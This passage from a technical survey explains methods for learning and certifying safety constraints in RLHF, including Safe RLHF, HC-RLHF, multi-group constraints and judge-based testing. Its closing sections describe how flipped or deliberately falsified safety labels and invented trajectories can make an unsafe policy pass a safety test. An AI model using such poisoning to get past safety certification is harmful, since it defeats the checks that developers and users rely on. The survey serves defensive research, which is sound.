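Even perfect policies can't be combined freely if safety means a limit on expected cost. Lin and Brown give an example with two steps and a cost limit of 1. One policy incurs a cost of 1 at the first step, and the other incurs it at the second. Choosing one at random at the start and following it throughout always gives a total cost of 1, which meets the limit. Following the first policy for one step and then switching to the second gives a total cost of 2, which exceeds it.

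Choosing one policy at the start keeps the expected cost below the limit in general, because that cost is a weighted average of the policies' costs, which are all below the limit. Lin and Brown suggest switching between policies less often, which makes it easier to stay below the limit but leaves fewer ways to do the new task.

### Learning a safe set from demonstrations

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same averaging argument to learn limits on expected cost from demonstrations instead of pairwise answers. The demonstrators may have different, unknown goals, but they all keep to the same unknown limits. Each cost must be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars.

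Their method describes each demonstrated policy by its average features and takes the convex hull of these points, which contains all their weighted averages. Any policy whose average features lie in the hull respects every limit, even if it switches behaviour midway. In the two-step example, let the features be the cost at each step. The demonstrated policies are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hull is the line segment between them. The switching policy at (1, 1) lies outside the hull. The method also excludes a policy at (0, 0), which has no cost at either step, because it might break another limit that the demonstrated policies all respect. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

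They also prove that a single shared penalty can't always replace such limits. Suppose a robot may take each of two actions at most half the time, so it has to alternate or toss a coin. A demonstrator who values the actions equally would follow this rule if both carried the same penalty. One who values the second action more by 1 would follow it only if that action's penalty were higher by exactly 1, so no shared penalty works for both demonstrators. The model of a personal reward plus a shared penalty therefore suits outright bans better than limits on averages.

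In tests on a 10 × 10 grid, the hull method consistently found safe policies, while none of the methods that inferred rewards did, even one that was given the demonstrators' true goals. In a driving simulation, the demonstrations showed only left and right turns, and the car then had to go straight. The hull method remained safe, though it sometimes failed to find a suitable policy and left the car standing before the intersection. The reward-based method usually avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances, and it broke the rules much more often on the new task. Lindner and colleagues suspect that the learned penalty was no longer the right size, which is a risk whenever a learned reward is added to a new task.

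The guarantee requires every demonstration to be safe. If the cost limit is 1 and one demonstration has an expected cost of 3, the hull includes that demonstration's policy, however many safe demonstrations there are.

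## Safety constraints learned from separate safety answers

A developer can ask raters about safety directly instead of inferring it from answers that mix safety with helpfulness. Raters say which of two responses is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. The developer learns a reward from the helpfulness answers and a cost from the harm answers, then trains a policy to maximize the reward while keeping the cost below a limit. The developer can test the policy's cost before release, but because the cost is learned from raters' answers, wrong answers can let an unsafe policy pass.

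### A reward to maximise and a cost to limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design for language models. Crowd workers first label each response safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. They then rank the responses to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, they rank a detailed reply above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

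Dai and colleagues fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model to the helpfulness answers. The harmlessness answers determine costs only up to an added constant, so they don't establish the cost at which a response becomes unsafe. Dai and colleagues therefore treat each safe or unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is 0. Training on these comparisons pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it.

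Let R(π) be the expected reward of policy π, C(π) its expected cost and b the limit. The constrained objective is:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

Its Lagrangian form is:

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of R(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

The original aim was to keep the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead, which lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later variant, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

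With λ fixed, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum, but here the developer sets the limit and training finds λ. Suppose the delivery robot must help at least five people per run on average. Following Courier in 40% of runs and Balanced in 60% meets this limit exactly and delivers an average of 8.2 parcels per run. No fixed weight reliably produces this mixture, because either policy alone scores as well as the mixture at a weight of 0.625 on parcels, and one of them scores better at any other weight.

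Dai and colleagues compared their method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than an adjustable λ. After three rounds of training, the share of responses that people flagged as harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness ratings had risen.

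Separating the questions also made raters more consistent. They agreed 66.5% of the time on safety and 69.0% on helpfulness, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The 33.5% disagreement on safety implies a flip rate of roughly 21%, using the earlier formula for independent errors.

### From a confidence bound to a final safety test

Training towards a limit doesn't guarantee that the policy meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test with this guarantee:

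P(expected cost of the returned policy ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability applies to the whole procedure, not to individual responses. With δ = 0.1, if a developer repeated the procedure many times on fresh data, at most 10% of the runs would return a policy over the limit. The procedure can also return no policy, which counts as safe, and the developer may then keep the old model.

The method, HC-RLHF, first divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. It then trains a candidate policy under a deliberately strict condition:

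mean cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ b

K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_m/√m

Here B is the number of examples in a training batch and m is the number of test prompts. The values t_B and t_m come from Student's t-distribution and are about 1.65 for large samples at δ = 0.05. The extra margin is needed because training evaluates many versions of the policy on the same prompts, so some will look safe by luck. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment.

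Finally, the candidate responds to the test prompts, and the cost model scores the responses. If s is the standard deviation of these scores, the upper confidence bound is:

U = mean cost + t_m × s/√m

The procedure returns the candidate only if U ≤ b. Suppose the limit b is 1.5, δ is 0.05, and the test costs have a mean of 1.40 and a standard deviation of 1. With 400 test prompts, U is 1.48 and the candidate passes. With 100, U is 1.57 and it fails. The training condition is much stricter. With batches of 64 and 400 test prompts, K is about 1, so training aims for a mean cost of at most 0.5.

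A policy over the limit can pass only if U falls below its true expected cost, which happens with probability at most δ because the test prompts were not used in training. The t-test requires the average of the test costs to be roughly normally distributed, and the guarantee also requires the prompts in use to resemble the test prompts. The algorithm as printed compares U with zero, so a developer with a different limit has to subtract that limit from each cost first.

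Chittepu and colleagues observed no failures in 30 trials with a small language model, δ = 0.1 and training sets of 1,000 examples. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable support for a rate below 10%. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show that the test catches unsafe ones. In a separate experiment with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

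It is unclear how much the stricter safety limit in HC-RLHF reduces helpfulness. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF on 55 and less helpful on 30. It rated HC-RLHF more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. A stricter limit can't raise the highest reward a policy could achieve, so the gain in helpfulness probably comes from other differences in training.

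All the pass and fail results, and therefore the guarantee, depend on the learned cost model. Chittepu and colleagues left out the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero point, and the remaining comparisons don't determine it. Adding 5 to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a fail.

### Constraints for several groups of raters

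The same structure can protect a group of people. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) learns separate rewards from a main group and a protected group, who judge the same pairs. The policy maximises the main group's expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, subject to the protected group's expected reward being at least J. This prevents a larger main group from outvoting the protected group, which can happen when everyone's answers determine a single reward.

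For a given λ, the best policy has the same form as in DPO, with r₁ + λr₂ as the reward, where r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rewards. Training then only has to find λ. Let e₂ be a high-confidence upper bound on the error in the learned r₂, given the number of answers. The ordinary algorithm may fall short of the required minimum by up to e₂, plus an optimization error that shrinks with more steps.

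A conservative version requires a policy's value under the learned reward to be at least J + e₂. If J is 0.5 and e₂ is 0.1, the learned value must be at least 0.6, and the true value is then at least 0.5. If the algorithm can't find a policy that meets this requirement, it reports this instead of returning an uncertified one. The bound on the main group's loss contains a term proportional to e₂, and halving that term takes about four times as many answers.

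Unlike HC-RLHF's test, this guarantee accounts for the error in the reward that comes from learning it from a limited number of answers. However, Latham and Moharrami assume that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are linear in known features and that the algorithm can calculate averages over prompts exactly. They warn that if the reward model is wrong, collecting more answers may not remove the error.

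They also point out that J has no meaning until something fixes the zero point of r₂. A developer could instead require an improvement over the reference policy, since that improvement depends only on reward differences. With several protected groups, each can have its own minimum, but at least one policy has to exceed all the minimums.

The experiment maximised safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness, using about 74,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. The estimated shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.239 under the reference policy to 0.0006 on the training data, and to zero on about 7,000 test comparisons. The learned safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The experiment didn't include an unconstrained policy for comparison, so we can't tell how much the helpfulness requirement reduced safety. The data contain two kinds of judgement rather than answers from two identified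 groups. The experiment also used a step-size rule that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Flipped safety answers can make the limit meaningless

Suppose an unsafe response has a true cost of 2, a reference response has a cost of 0, and the limit is 1.5. At a flip rate of 0.2, the earlier formula gives the unsafe response a learned cost of about 0.99, so it passes. The highest possible learned cost at this flip rate is 1.39, so even a catastrophic response would pass. A flip rate of 8.3% is enough to lower the learned cost of a response with a true cost of 2 to 1.5.

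The table shows upper 95% confidence bounds on the cost of this response, assuming the recorded answers split exactly as expected. The last column corrects for the true flip rate of 0.2.

| Comparisons with the reference | Upper bound, ordinary fit | Upper bound, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.66 | no finite bound |
| 100 | 1.36 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.02 | 2.1 |

With 30 answers, the ordinary fit is uncertain enough that a cautious test rejects the response. With 100 or more, the test wrongly accepts it, and more data only increases confidence in that decision. With the corrected fit, the test rejects the response every time.

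At ε = 0.2, a true cost of 1.5 is learned as 0.80, so a developer who knows the flip rate could lower a limit of 1.5 on single responses to 0.80. This doesn't work for averages, for the same reason that the learned rewards favoured the dangerous gamble. If 10% of a policy's responses have a cost of 20 and the rest have a cost of −2, the true average is 0.2, which is above a limit of zero. At the same flip rate, even with a correctly placed zero, the learned average is −0.75, so the policy passes.

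Rare, severe harms can cause the Bradley–Terry model to underestimate costs, even when no answers are flipped. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) changes the model to reduce this underestimation. It still assumes that the answers contain no noise or inconsistency, and leaves noisy judgements and attacks to future work.

In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) have raters label each clip of a robot's behaviour safe or unsafe, instead of comparing clips for safety. The system learns a policy directly from those labels and the answers about quality, because errors in learned rewards and costs accumulate over long tasks. But a wrong label then affects the policy directly, and developers have no separate cost model to test.

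### Testing with imperfect judges

One way to avoid the shrinkage is to measure how often responses are unsafe, using a judge with known error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge. Comparing its verdicts with human labels on a small set of responses gives its true positive rate (TPR), the share of unsafe responses it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of safe responses it flags.

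If the highest acceptable failure rate is α, a model exactly at that limit should have this share of its responses flagged:

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

With a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.2 and α = 0.1, the threshold is 26%. The test then lowers it to allow for chance and for errors in the two estimated rates. With 10,000 judged responses and 500 human labels, 50 of them for unsafe responses, the threshold at 95% confidence is about 23%. A model's estimated failure rate would have to be below about 5% to establish that its true rate is below 10%. With ten times as many human labels, an estimate below about 8% would be enough.

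A test that ignores judge errors can certify an unsafe model. A judge that misses half of all failures and raises no false alarms would flag only 9% of responses from a model that fails 18% of the time. The corrected test avoids this if the human labels are right and the judge makes errors at the same rates on the larger set. It could serve as a separate check on a policy trained with a learned cost.

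A guarantee on cost requires a correct model of how people answer, a known or bounded error rate, a cost scale that doesn't come only from the noisy comparisons, and test prompts similar to those the system receives in use. The methods differ in which of these conditions they check.

| Requirement | Dai and colleagues | Chittepu and colleagues | Latham and Moharrami | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
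| Correct answer model | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Uses measured judge errors instead |
| Known or bounded error rate | Spot-checked, but not used in the limit | Not checked | Not checked | Estimated from human labels |
| Independent cost scale | Separate labels fix zero, but can also be wrong | Not fixed | Developer must supply it | Uses the failure rate directly |
| Prompts like those in use | Adds adversarial prompts, but no formal check | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

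Dai and colleagues spot-checked 10% of the data, and researchers approved at least 90% of the answers. This suggests that the answers were not grossly careless, but a flip rate of 10% would still let the response with a true cost of 2 pass a limit of 1.5.

### Deliberately false safety answers

No published method appears to guarantee that a separate cost limit is met when an attacker chooses which safety answers to falsify. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) comes close, with versions of DPO that allow for a limited number of adversarial label flips. It describes robust learning from a fixed dataset under such attacks as a gap in the literature. Ni and Lai also allow for a limited number of such flips, but they bound the shortfall in return, not a separate cost.

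Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied attacks on high-confidence tests that use records of an old policy to check that a new one is at least as good. These tests give each recorded run a weight, which is larger if the new policy would be more likely to produce that run. An attacker can therefore invent a run with a high return and a very large weight. In a diabetes simulation and a small grid world, adding one such run to 1,500 genuine ones made a worse policy pass under one weighting method, while another method required 49 invented runs.

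The defence, Panacea, caps the weights using a user-supplied upper limit on the number of false runs. In the diabetes simulation, a strict setting raised the number of false runs needed to defeat the more fragile method from 1 to 65. Panacea protects against false test data, but false safety answers corrupt the cost model that scores the test responses. HC-RLHF's test could therefore pass an unsafe policy even if all its prompts and responses were genuine.

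The conservative method of Latham and Moharrami is a possible starting point, because its safety margin can use any valid limit on the error in the learned reward. A corruption-robust estimator could in principle supply that limit, but the limit would have to hold for every response, not just on average. In the vase example, 24 false answers changed the estimated penalty by about 2.1, so with ordinary fitting the margin would have to be at least that large for runs that differ by one broken vase.
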